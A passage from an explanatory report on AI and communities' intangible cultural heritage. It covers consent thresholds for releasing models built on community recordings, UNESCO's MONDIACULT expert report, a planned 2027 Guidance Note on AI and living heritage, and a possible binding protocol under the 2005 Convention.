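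It would also make sense to require broader agreement for decisions that nobody can undo. A tribe can take a speech tool on its own server offline if people turn against it, so a council's approval may be enough. Releasing a model that anyone can download is permanent, so a substantial minority should probably be able to stop it. If a family refuses, developers can leave out its recordings, but this will only partly help if its neighbours sing nearly the same song.

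### UNESCO's planned guidance

UNESCO has begun to take up these questions. At MONDIACULT, its world conference on cultural policy, it launched a report by an independent expert group on 30 September 2025. AI was one of the conference's eight main themes. ICCSD's *A New Expert Report from UNESCO Explores How AI is Transforming Culture* (2026) describes the group's task as exploring the effects of AI on the whole cultural sector. Living heritage is only one part of that sector, alongside fields such as film and publishing. The experts call on governments to counter algorithmic homogenisation, but no country has to follow their advice.

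More specific advice should follow. In December 2025 the committee that runs the 2003 Convention encouraged its secretariat to develop guidance on using digital tools for safeguarding while addressing the risks to communities. Fumiko Ohinata, the Convention's secretary, writes in the Hellenic Ministry of Culture's conference programme that UNESCO will hold expert meetings and consultations during 2027, leading to a Guidance Note on AI and living heritage. The programme also lists questions such a note would have to answer, including who decides which cultural materials become data, and how to obtain communities' consent and give them credit, control and a fair share of the benefits.

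Ohinata describes the timing as good because AI has only just begun to enter the lives of tradition bearers. That is true of their own use of AI, but companies had already trained several generations of models on whatever they found online, and the note cannot reverse this. The note could still influence the next archive that receives an offer from a developer. Governments could also make its terms a condition of heritage grants, which would give it some force over projects that depend on public money.

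A separate UNESCO effort might produce a protocol on AI that binds the countries that ratify it. The protocol would be added to UNESCO's 2005 Convention, which concerns the diversity of cultural expressions and deals mostly with the creative industries. A large majority of the countries in the Convention support the idea, according to Szczepanski (2026), in *AI*. They would have to negotiate the protocol first, and WIPO's experience is not encouraging.

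The committee of the 2003 Convention met again in Xiamen, China, from 30 November to 5 December 2026. Neither Xinhua's *UNESCO meeting in China adds 60 elements to intangible cultural heritage lists* (2026) nor Cai's local report on the closing day, *联合国教科文组织第21届非遗大会在厦闭幕* (2026), mentions a decision on AI. The committee passed its guidance note on climate change at a regular session in Paraguay in December 2024, according to Holtorf (2024), one of the experts who contributed to it. It could likewise pass the note on AI at its next session, in Uganda in 2027, if the consultations finish in time.
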